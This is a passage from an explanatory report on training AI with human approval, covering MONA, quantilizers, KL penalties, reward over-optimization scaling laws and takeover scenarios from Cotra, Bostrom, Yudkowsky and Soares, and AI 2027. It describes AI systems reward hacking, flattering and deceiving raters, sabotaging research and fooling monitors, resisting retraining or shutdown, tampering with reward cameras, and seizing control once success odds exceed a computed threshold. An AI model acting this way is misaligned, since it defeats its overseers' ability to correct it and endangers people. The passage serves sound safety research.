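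Ordinary chatbot training on human ratings is already about as short-sighted as MONA, yet it still produces sycophancy and convincing wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest that the agent could explain its action before the overseer rates it, but warn that this can make one-step reward hacking more likely. The explanation could help the overseer understand the plan, but it is also the agent's best chance to mislead them.

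Having only one-step tricks to worry about is still an advantage. In a discussion of the method, one commenter argued that it is much easier to fool a person about the result of a weeks-long task than about a single step. This seems right if the step is small, since Hugh can check one paragraph of a contract against its source more easily than he can judge a finished merger.

MONA therefore depends on the size of a step, as Christiano's proposal did. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, while keeping it well below what the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. A step might be a long piece of work for a weak agent, but they don't know how small it would have to be for an agent far more capable than people.

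Very small steps are hard to rate, so the DeepMind researchers who developed decoupled approval expect real uses to involve broader instructions, such as "go to the kitchen". A single instruction like this could set off a series of movements that tampers with the ratings, which is one reason they combined short horizons with decoupling.

### What it costs

A MONA agent isn't trying to maximize total reward, so almost by definition it will earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for their method to find AlphaGo's move 37.

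The MONA paper also proves that the method can do better than copying an expert. If the approval for each action equals the score the expert would go on to get after it, MONA chooses the action that would lead to the best score with the expert taking over afterwards. It therefore does at least as well as the expert from every situation. If the approval instead reflects perfect play, MONA plays perfectly. The agent is thus limited by the overseer's foresight rather than by short-sighted training itself, but the proof assumes better foresight than any real overseer has.

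In January 2025, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for existing systems. They expected that developers would detect and correct most reward hacking, and advised them to try better monitoring first. They thought MONA might become necessary once agents could learn to evade the monitors. One critic doubted that hidden long-term reward hacking would be a problem even for AI systems that could greatly speed up safety research. The critic would have advised companies to give up performance for other safety measures instead.

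In the Hugging Face attack, agents spent days studying their scorer, which makes it harder to dismiss such plans as hypothetical. But nobody has shown that long-horizon training caused the attack, or that a shorter horizon would have prevented it.

### Replacing perfect approval with a learned model

In the camera experiment, the approval came from a program that had been given the intended behaviour. Real developers would have to train a model to give the approval. Heath (2026) tried this on the same small board in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

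Heath, an independent researcher, first checked the original result against the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, without repeating their full training runs. The ordinary agent covered the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA agent with perfect approval never did this and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

Heath then trained two simple models on examples of moves. One predicted how likely a move was to be part of the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to be part of the trick. The approval given to the agent was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes and mostly failed at the task.

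As Heath also notes, this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can hardly push a block has little chance to cheat with one. The best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results come from single runs. With longer training, the agent might learn the task, or it might learn to cover the camera. The pilot does show that the original result depended heavily on perfect approval.

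### Whether short-sighted training makes short-sighted agents

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training has few benefits and that people were confusing it with myopic thinking. An agent trained one step at a time may still think far ahead, because predicting approval of an action can require predicting its consequences. If Hugh approves of chess moves that help to win, the agent has to work out which moves those are.

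Ngo also pointed out that designers can convert any set of approvals into rewards that favour the same behaviour under long-horizon training. The reward for an action is its approval minus the highest approval available in the next situation. Suppose Hugh gives drafting a report an approval of 6 and phoning the client an approval of 7. The best action after drafting has an approval of 5, the best action after phoning has an approval of 7, and either one ends the task. Drafting earns 6 − 5 = 1 and the final action earns 5, for a total of 6. Phoning earns 7 − 7 = 0 and the final action earns 7, for a total of 7. An agent that maximizes total reward therefore phones the client, as does an agent that picks the action with the highest approval at each step.

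Rohin Shah, who later became the senior researcher on MONA, agreed with all of this but still thought myopic training was useful. In his view, a small mistake in a reward can easily make a disastrous plan the best one, while a small mistake in approval rarely does. He gave the example of a program that learned to drive a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing a race. A person asked to approve each move wouldn't have approved of going in circles.

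Ngo replied that this works only for tasks where people already know which moves are good. To train an agent that finds new strategies, Hugh has to estimate what each action will lead to and how good that result would be, which brings back the difficulties of rewarding results. If Hugh approves of whatever he expects to produce more berries, he'll approve of actions that give the agent more power to gather berries. Shah answered that Hugh would disapprove once he saw the agent trying to take over the world. Alex Turner added that a dangerous plan would require many separate approvals that all favored it, but Ngo didn't think they were separate, since Hugh bases all of them on the same expectation about the future.

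Shah's answer works well for plans that Hugh can recognize, such as driving in circles, but it is weaker for manipulation, which succeeds only when Hugh doesn't recognize it. Ngo also warned that if Hugh reviewed a whole series of actions before approving them, and the series misled him about the result, he would reward every step of the deception. The loan experiment with the frozen copy later showed a similar effect.

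Farquhar and colleagues accept that removing an incentive from training doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. Language models, for example, learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. A MONA agent might also have acquired a lasting character from earlier training, and pursue long plans that MONA never rewarded. The danger is greatest when two actions have equal approval. If Hugh would give the same rating to thorough tests and lazy ones, one-step training won't favor either, and an agent with a long-term aim can choose whichever serves that aim.

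## Limits on how hard the agent searches for a high rating

Small steps and short horizons change what a rating covers, but the agent still takes the highest-rated action. Other proposals leave the ratings as they are and limit how hard the agent searches for the highest-rated action.

Suppose Arthur can choose among a million budget memos. Hugh would rate one of them 1 because it misleads him, and he would rate the others at most 0.9. Arthur would send the misleading memo one time in a million if it chose at random, but every time if it chose the memo Hugh would rate highest.

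This is the optimizer's curse again, and it is worst among the highest-rated options because there is usually a limit to how good an option can really be. A budget memo can only be so clear and accurate, so once an agent has found the good memos, it can raise the rating further only by finding one that the overseer overrates more.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe. For example, an untrained robot just falls over, while a superintelligent one can rearrange the world to suit a bad objective. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that judge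 actions directly, as Hugh's ratings do, but the misleading memo shows that searching hard for a high rating can go wrong there too.

### Quantilizers

In a paper MIRI announced in November 2015, its research fellow Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary actions instead of taking the single best.

The designers choose a fraction q and supply a base distribution B, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary behaviour, for example in a record of what human employees do. The quantilizer ranks the actions by rating and keeps the highest-rated ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by their probabilities in B. It imitates people when q is 1, and as q shrinks towards 0 it comes closer to always choosing the highest-rated action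 that people ever take.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely safe, even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q, so it divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. Its probability Q(a) of taking any action a is therefore at most B(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

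expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(a)h(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful or where the ratings are wrong.

If one ordinary action in a million manipulates Hugh and q is 0.01, the chance of manipulation is at most one in 10,000 per choice. Over 1,000 choices, the total chance can reach about 10%. A quantilizer is therefore much safer than a maximizer for a few important decisions, but less reassuring for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day.

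The limit also weakens if the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With q at 0.01, each step can become 100 times as likely as in ordinary behaviour, so a given three-step plan can become a million times as likely. A three-step manipulation that people would carry out once in a billion attempts could then happen once in a thousand. Designers can avoid this by ranking whole plans, but then they need to know how common whole plans are.

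Taylor proved that a quantilizer offers the best possible guarantee if the designers know only that ordinary behaviour is acceptable on average and that the ratings don't greatly understate any action's value. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, showed that the guarantee disappears if ratings can understate value without limit. Suppose 1% of ordinary actions would save Hugh's company and another 1% would ruin it, and the ratings reflect neither effect. The two effects cancel out, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless on average. But if the ruinous actions happen to have the highest ratings, a quantilizer with q set to 0.01 chooses only ruinous actions.

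Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the ordinary agents in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the robot game. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers had to learn from limited examples of play, which may explain some of the gap between theory and results.

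### When manipulation is ordinary

How well the bound protects against manipulation depends on how rare manipulation is in the base distribution, and people often flatter their bosses. Suppose 5% of ordinary messages to managers contain flattery and Hugh gives these the highest ratings. With q at 0.5, the quantilizer flatters him 10% of the time. Lowering q makes it search harder for a high rating, so it flatters him half the time at 0.1 and every time at 0.05 or less.

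Quantilizers are therefore best at preventing exotic manipulation, such as the mind-changing argument that Christiano's commenters imagined, because people rarely send such arguments. They are much worse at preventing flattery, selective summaries and overconfidence, which are the problems researchers have found in chatbots.

Designers could first remove manipulative messages from the base distribution, but they would have to recognize manipulation to do this. If they remove only the obvious flattery, subtle flattery will make up a larger share of the remaining messages.

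### Penalties for straying from a reference model

Developers of chatbots use a looser limit, the usual RLHF penalty for drifting away from the starting model, or reference model. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖B) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/B(x)),

where P(x) is the trained model's probability of giving answer x and B(x) is the reference model's. The result, in units called nats, is zero if the two models behave identically. If the reference model flatters users 10% of the time and the trained model does so 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats.

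Training then looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(P‖B),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution makes each answer's probability proportional to B(x)e^(r(x)/β), where r(x) is its reward. If flattering answers earn one point more than plain ones, a β of 0.5 raises flattery from 10% to 45%. A weaker penalty, with β at 0.2, lets it rise to 94%.

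Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that this happens whenever agreement with a user's false belief is over-represented among the reference model's high-reward answers. Rare answers with extremely high rewards can be enough when the penalty is weak. The researchers propose subtracting a further penalty for agreement, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. This penalty targets the problem directly, but developers must first identify the bad behaviour. It also doesn't remove sycophancy already present in the reference model.

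A KL penalty limits average drift, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 drifts at most ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, and takes a one-in-a-million action at most 0.01% of the time. A model limited only to an average drift of 4.6 nats could take that action about 38% of the time.

Best-of-n sampling is closer to a quantilizer. The system draws n answers from the reference model, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. This can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model, so best-of-100 has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Like a quantilizer, it can still favor flattering answers. If 10% of the reference model's answers are flattering and these always score highest, the best of 16 is flattering 81% of the time.

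A developer can also approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 answers, keeping the ten best and picking one of them at random. It is less clear how to train an agent to behave this way by itself. A participant in a discussion in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought called this an open problem.

### Over-optimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of what happens as a model drifts. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on its judgements. They then optimized language models against the proxies, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

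For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and its training data. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, for example, the gold score rises until the model has drifted 7.4 nats. It then falls, and at about 55 nats the model is no better than when it started.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Correcting for the training's tendency to favour long answers didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

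In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a model should drift given the amount of preference data behind its reward model. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. If K is much smaller than ln M, the developer wastes some of the data. If it is much larger, the extra drift brings no further benefit and risks over-optimization.

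Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles ln M, so the developer can roughly double the permitted drift, but the achievable improvement rises by only about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well, including when the researchers added random noise to the judgements.

As in the earlier work, the researchers used a gold model in place of people and defined its scores as correct, so more data brought the proxy closer to the correct scores. More of Hugh's ratings could instead teach the proxy his mistakes, and a limit that loosens as data grows would then allow more drift towards them.

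### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if rating errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose one in a million of the original model's answers has a reward at least 1,000 points too high. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 points, with a KL divergence from the original of only 0.08 nats. If one answer in a trillion is overrated by a million points, the model can get the same 10 points by giving such answers once in 100,000 times, and the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. With a heavy enough tail, the model's average reward can rise without limit while the divergence stays close to zero and the model becomes no more useful.

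If the errors are light-tailed, like those on a bell curve, very large ones are too rare for this to work. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are also unrelated to an answer's real quality, loosening the penalty eventually produces very good answers.

Two open-source reward models looked light-tailed in tests, which also included a search for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these texts 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts, so it can't rule out rare errors, but heavy tails probably weren't the main problem for these models.

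This leaves the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves unexplained. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are related to quality, so that whatever earns an answer too much reward also makes it worse. Hugh's ratings could have this problem, since leaving out the caveats makes a report both more pleasing and less accurate.

A bounded scale prevents the heavy-tailed failure, because Hugh can't overrate anything by 1,000 points on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't help with the misleading budget memo, because the agent will choose that memo even if Hugh rates it only slightly above all the other options.

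### Staying close to an imitation

A penalty for straying from Hugh's own behaviour would keep Arthur from doing anything Hugh would never do. But Arthur has only a model that imitates Hugh. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the difference between the person and the imitator matters most in unfamiliar situations. A careful imitator that has never seen Hugh handle a merger can't be sure what he would do, so it gives some probability to many actions he would never take, especially simple ones. Arthur can choose one of these for its high reward without straying far from the imitator.

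Cohen and colleagues studied an idealized imitator that considers every possible computer program. They proved that after an unfamiliar event that is simple to describe, an agent can follow a nearly reward-maximizing policy while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator small. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

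They also tried a small practical version. A language model played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies, written by another copy of the model, sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. The teacher used most of the budget at the start, because once a conversation had gone quiet, the reference model also expected silence. With 10 nats, the teacher still moved towards silence, with moderate success. An event that uses 10 nats has a probability of about one in 22,000 under the reference model, and the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student.

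The experiment shows that a modest total budget may give little protection, although it didn't involve manipulating anyone. Longer conversations didn't make silence less frequent, so a small average drift per word can be misleading.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of several plausible models of Hugh. If one of those models gives a memo zero probability, Arthur can't send it. When the models disagree too much, Arthur asks for help. In theory, this restores a limit at least as strict as one based on Hugh himself, as long as one of the models is right about him. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The imitator would also be permitted any manipulation that Hugh practises.

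### Stopping at good enough

A satisficer accepts any action that reaches a set standard instead of looking for the best one. If Hugh sets the standard at 0.8, Arthur can send the first memo it expects him to rate at least 0.8, and has no reason to keep looking for one he would rate 1.

This removes the pressure to find the most extreme memo, but a misleading memo can pass as easily as an honest one. An honest account of a failed project might take a week to write and be rated 0.7, while a misleading one might take ten minutes and be rated 0.85. An agent that stops at the first acceptable memo would send the misleading one because it is ready sooner.

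Raising the standard can also increase the share of acceptable memos that are manipulative. Suppose 1% of possible memos are manipulative, and Hugh would rate all of them above 0.8 but only 1% of the honest ones that highly. With a standard of 0.8, about half of the acceptable memos are manipulative. If he lowers the standard to 0.6 and half the honest memos pass, only about 2% of the acceptable ones are manipulative.

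Unlike a quantilizer, a satisficer has no limit on how unusual its actions can be. If no ordinary memo reaches 0.8, it may keep searching until it finds the one in a million that misleads Hugh. If the designers ask it to be as sure as possible of reaching 0.8, it is again maximizing, now over the probability of getting that rating, which a yes-man is more certain to give than an honest Hugh.

### What the limits cost

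A quantilizer doesn't distinguish brilliant actions from manipulative ones, so its cap applies to both. If a professional Go player would choose a move like AlphaGo's move 37 once in 10,000 games, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would choose it at most once in 100 games. It would never play a move that no person would ever think of.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that limiting the amount of optimization would significantly reduce performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and not only the harmful part, and that the safety gained probably wouldn't justify the loss. That seems right for tasks such as inventing a drug, where ordinary attempts almost always fail. The loss is much smaller for budget memos, where the top 1% of human work is very good and hardly anyone needs better.

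Someone still has to choose q, and the safest value isn't obvious. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) poses the open question of when a quantilizing agent could adjust its own cutoff as it learns.

Developers will be tempted to make q smaller. If ratings follow a bell curve, the top 1% of actions are rated on average 2.7 standard deviations higher than the typical action, and the top 0.1% are rated 3.4 higher. A developer who changes q from 0.01 to 0.001 gets this improvement immediately. In the earlier example, the change also raises the limit on the chance of manipulation over 1,000 choices from about 10% to 63%, but it may be months before anyone notices. Hugh might even approve the change if Arthur proposes it, since the memos he has seen from the agent with the smaller q look better.

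Developers do have a commercial reason to limit the search, because their models get worse past the peak of the over-optimization curve. But they have to measure quality to find that peak, and if they measure it by asking hurried raters, actual approval may still be rising after considered approval has started to fall. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, a developer who tracked only the evaluators' approval would have seen no reason to stop.

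## Whether takeover stories show manipulated raters or seized machines

An agent that raises its ratings by fooling people still depends on those people, who may catch on, change their minds or switch it off. If the agent cared about its ratings over a long enough period, it would do better to control whatever produces them. Stories about AI takeover, by novelists and researchers alike, often rely on this argument. In some, the AI manipulates the people who approve of it, and in others it takes over the equipment that records their approval.

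### From a high rating to control of the ratings

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) use a box like this in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* to show that an agent could go wrong even if the judgement behind its reward were perfect.

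The agent has to learn from experience what makes its reward high, and two explanations fit everything it has seen. The reward could be the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. To find out, the agent can hold a paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If the box shows 0.6 and the reward is 1, the second explanation is right. The agent's reward does come from the camera, so no observation will refute the second explanation.

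The agent risks very little by trying the paper. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 a step and 1,000 steps remain, for a total of 700. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the camera is what matters. If it isn't, the agent loses at most one step's reward and still earns at least 699.3. If it is, the agent can earn about 1,000. The expected total from trying the paper is 0.9 × 699.3 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 729, so the agent tries it.

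The agent now has to protect its flow of 1s from people who will want to take the paper away, and from fires and power cuts. It can always make an interruption a little less likely by adding guards, spare cameras and power stations, but these use energy and materials that people need to live. In an article for the technology site The Decoder, the researchers concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

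An agent that might lose the struggle has to weigh its chances. Suppose it expects an average reward of c while people are in charge, 1 after a successful takeover and f after a failed one. An attempt pays if its chance of success is greater than

(c − f)/(1 − f).

With c at 0.7 and f at 0, the agent waits until its chance of success is above 70%. Until then it keeps working, and people see nothing wrong.

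The argument assumes that the agent plans far ahead, thinks of the explanation involving the camera without being strongly predisposed to reject it, and has some realistic way of beating the people who would stop it. An agent that maximized only its next reward might still hold up the paper, but it would gain nothing from guarding the paper next week. Cohen and his co-authors discuss short horizons, imitation and quantilizers as remedies but have concerns about each.

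### Whether training on reward makes an agent want reward

The agent with the camera wants reward by definition. Turner, who also argued against building agents that search for high grades, denies that training an agent with reward will usually make it want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimizer if it would rather get the reward and no pizza.

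On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it, so the agent may end up liking pizza or just having a habit of walking to the kitchen. It would then have no reason to seize the machine that hands out the rewards. Similarly, someone whose parents praised them for eating vegetables can learn to like vegetables without spending their life chasing praise. Reward hacking in current language models mostly fits this account too. A model that stores the expected answers to a program's tests has found an unintended solution, but the reward itself need not be its goal.

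Turner later limited his claim to training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without the agent predicting rewards and using them to plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, reports an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's view conflicts less than it seems to with that of Cohen and his co-authors, because they describe a planner that chooses actions by the reward it expects, while he is mostly describing agents that don't plan this way. His argument is also less reassuring about Arthur, the approval-directed agent, because Arthur's program explicitly compares predicted ratings.

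Training might still happen to produce an agent that wants reward, because such an agent would do well in training. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examine how far a given motive would lead an AI to act in ways that training favours. Training would favour an AI that wants to score well. It would also favour one that wants something quite different, such as to maximize the number of paperclips in the long run, and scores well to gain influence. An AI with a jumble of motives that add up to good scores would do equally well. All three behave alike in training, so developers can't tell from good scores which one they have.

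How an AI pursues its motive also matters in some cases. Mallen and Shlegeris consider an AI that wants a high reward number in the log files. If it edits the logs without changing the reward used in training, nothing in training would reinforce the behaviour. Even "recorded approval" can therefore mean either the number in a file that people read or the number that training uses to change the agent.

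Mallen uses "fitness-seeking" to cover reward-seeking and other motives centred on doing well in training and tests. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), he writes that the misalignment of current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. He considers fitness-seekers much safer in many ways than "classic schemers", which behave well only until they can pursue a long-term aim of their own. One reason, from a discussion of the behavioural selection model, is that a fitness-seeker, such as an AI that wants a good score on its current task, probably wants fewer resources and for a shorter time.

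Mallen still thinks these AIs could contribute to people losing control. In *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), he gives rough, weakly held judgements of how likely different kinds of these AIs are to take over directly, and says much of the risk probably comes through other mechanisms. He also speculates that an AI that cares about rewards whenever they arrive might help future AIs take over because it expects them to reward it afterwards. Christiano worried about the same thing when he imagined a future Arthur rewriting old ratings.

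### Who is left to approve

An AI's behavior after a takeover would depend partly on which kind of approval it wanted. If it wanted recorded approval, it could control the database and wouldn't need people. If it wanted actual approval, it would still need people to approve of it, though it could alter them or create new ones. An AI that wanted considered approval would gain little from force, because approval from someone it had drugged or deceived wouldn't count.

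A simple test for takeover stories is to look at what happens to the overseers. The test is this report's own interpretation and doesn't come from the stories. It can mislead when an AI wants something other than approval. Such an AI may kill its overseers because it only needed their permission, or keep them alive for reasons unrelated to their opinions. The test therefore also has to account for the AI's aims in the story.

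In some takeover stories, such as one Christiano published in 2021, automated systems instead gain control of the sensors that should show people whether things are going well.

### Alex and its three kinds of reward

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes an imaginary company, Magma, that trains an AI model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex learns partly from people's ratings and partly from other scores, such as whether its code runs quickly. Cotra assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to make Alex extremely capable, and that Magma takes only basic safety measures. If all three are true, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not. She calls the story simplified and doesn't consider it the most likely course of events.

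During training, Alex comes to understand the way people rate it at least as well as Magma's engineers understand it. If the raters believe something false, Alex scores higher by agreeing with them than by correcting them. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get higher ratings by keeping quiet.

If Magma hires more careful raters and punishes the lies it finds, Alex will behave well in nearly every ordinary situation. But if even a few situations still reward deceit, Alex will score highest by behaving well while watching for them, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". Alex is then manipulating its raters before it has any power, although the harm so far is similar to that done by employees who flatter their bosses.

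Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work. They design better chips and better versions of themselves, until the engineers can no longer follow what is happening and have to base the rewards on crude signs such as rising profits. Cotra considers several things Alex might want from its rewards at that point:

| What Alex wants | How Alex secures it | What Alex still needs people for |
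|---|---|---|
| A high number in Magma's records | Seizes the datacentre and edits the records | Nothing |
| Certain people to enter high numbers | Takes those people hostage | Entering the numbers |
| Certain people to believe Alex is doing well | Controls what they see, or alters their minds | Believing it |

In the first case, people are only a threat to the records. In the last, Alex might surround its overseers with false reports, or use drugs, brain surgery or indoctrination. It might also kill the less gullible overseers and breed more docile people. Both outcomes fit the test. The hostages fit it less well, because they are alive and entering top marks while their actual approval of Alex is presumably very low. A surviving rater is therefore not always evidence that an AI wants to be liked.

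Cotra also considers a version in which Alex, instead of wanting reward, has picked up a mix of other motives, as people did from evolution. She expects that most of these motives would also be easier to satisfy if Magma could no longer retrain Alex or switch it off. In this version, Alex sought its overseers' approval only to stay in use.

If Magma caught Alex in a failed attempt, the company's obvious response would be to give it a large negative reward. In the earlier formula, lowering f from 0 to −10 raises the chance of success Alex needs from 70% to about 97%. Cotra worries that Alex would learn to wait for better odds, which it would eventually have if people kept making it more capable.

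Raising c, the reward for cooperating, has a similar effect. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs what they want when doing so takes few resources, as long as nobody catches them behaving dangerously. If Alex averaged a reward of 0.99 and a failed takeover would leave it with 0, an attempt would raise its expected reward only if it were more than 99% likely to succeed. This approach suits a reward-seeker because recording a high number in a database takes almost no resources.

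Cotra's argument raises a problem for the proposal. Magma can't give Alex the maximum score every time during training, because Alex improves only if better work earns a higher score. Magma could perhaps give full marks to models that no longer learn from their ratings, but Alex keeps training on the job. Satiation also works best on an AI that stops wanting more once it has a good score. An AI that wants the highest possible total over a million years would still gain a lot from the last 0.01.

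### Smiles, electrodes and delighted users

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an AI with the goal "Make us smile", which paralyses people's faces into permanent smiles once it is powerful enough. If its designers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The people survive because the AI needs their faces, but their opinions don't affect whether it achieves its goal. A smile here is closer to a sensor reading than to approval, as in the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky about smiling faces.

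Bostrom also describes a case with an actual overseer, which fits the question better. An AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do that only by being useful, so it answers his questions, makes money and has a delightful personality. Later it realizes that electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain would please him far more reliably. If he could still stop it, it hides the idea until he no longer can.

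This AI doesn't manipulate the sponsor at first, because honest service is its best way to please him. It starts deceiving him only when it has a plan he would reject. The sponsor survives and is permanently delighted, as the test predicts for an AI that wants someone's actual reaction. He would have rated the electrodes very low if asked beforehand.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares update the idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An imaginary company, Galvanic, trains a chatbot called Mink to delight its users and keep them paying. In the simplest version, Mink ends up wanting exactly that. But instead of relying on customers as they are now, a powerful Mink could get delight more easily from people on drugs, or from people it had bred to be easily delighted and kept in cages. If what Mink wants is slightly more complicated, artificial conversation partners satisfy it better than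 people do, and it has no further use for people.

In the Mink story, the caged people are overseers who have been reshaped, and the artificial partners are replacements for overseers. Nobody would have predicted either from Mink's training record, because ordinary customers were the only source of delight during training. Asking Mink what it wanted wouldn't have helped, because it would lie, according to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

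Training may not remove such an odd motive, because in Mink's case the motive is not a disadvantage. A Mink that secretly prefers artificial partners can earn the same scores as one that is fond of its customers, as long as both only ever talk to customers. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* lists, among the questions readers raise, whether training would remove a motive like this, since wanting the wrong thing sounds like a disadvantage.

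Critics have objected, fairly, that the chapter relies on invented examples and offers almost no experimental evidence that current training gives AIs such alien motives. In Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, a chatbot did learn to encourage harmful choices because those choices led to better feedback. This supports the early part of Mink's story, but no experiment tests the part about the cages.

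### The approving creatures of AI 2027

AI 2027, a 2025 forecast in story form by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In the one where the race between American and Chinese companies continues, the overseers die after spending years approving of AIs that were working against them.

The trouble starts with Agent-3, a model built by the company OpenBrain. Its training strongly inclines it to do what looks good to its overseers. The forecast mentions impressing and flattering people among the habits that such training might turn into goals. Agent-3's successor, Agent-4, mainly wants to write working code, solve problems, learn and gain power. It sabotages research that might expose it. When people ask about its work, it pretends the subject is beyond them and gives needlessly confusing explanations.

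Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds signs of this. A joint committee of company and government representatives considers the evidence and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 knows what would alarm the committee and what would increase its trust, so it makes sure nothing alarming appears and produces plenty that is reassuring. Senior officials come to rely on it for hours every day.

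The takeover in AI 2027 doesn't require a mind-changing argument. AI 2027 doesn't rely on a superintelligence talking a typical person into betraying their country, because its forecasters aren't sure that is possible. They think the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary lobbyist. Agent-5 could perhaps launch a coup in late 2027, but people might still manage to shut it down, so it keeps collecting permissions.

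An American and a Chinese AI later agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which people believe will serve both countries. By 2030, it has permission to build factories almost everywhere. When people get in the way, it releases biological weapons that kill most of them within hours, and drones hunt down the rest. Robots scan the victims' brains for later study or revival.

The AIs then reshape the Earth to suit Agent-4, partly by creating new approvers. These are bioengineered creatures, as different from people as corgis are from wolves, that sit in office-like rooms, read about the AIs' progress and enthusiastically approve of it. The forecast says only that this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

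The AIs would have had no reason to make the creatures if they had wanted only power or high numbers in a file, so at least one drive seems to need a living thing that reacts with approval. On this reading, Agent-4 wants actual approval but doesn't care whose, which would make the ending an extreme case of replacing the overseer. The forecast doesn't name the drive, though, so linking it to the flattery that earlier training encouraged is only a guess. Approval is also a minor concern for Agent-4, and it explains the creatures much better than the killing.

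### Machines that serve and machines that ask

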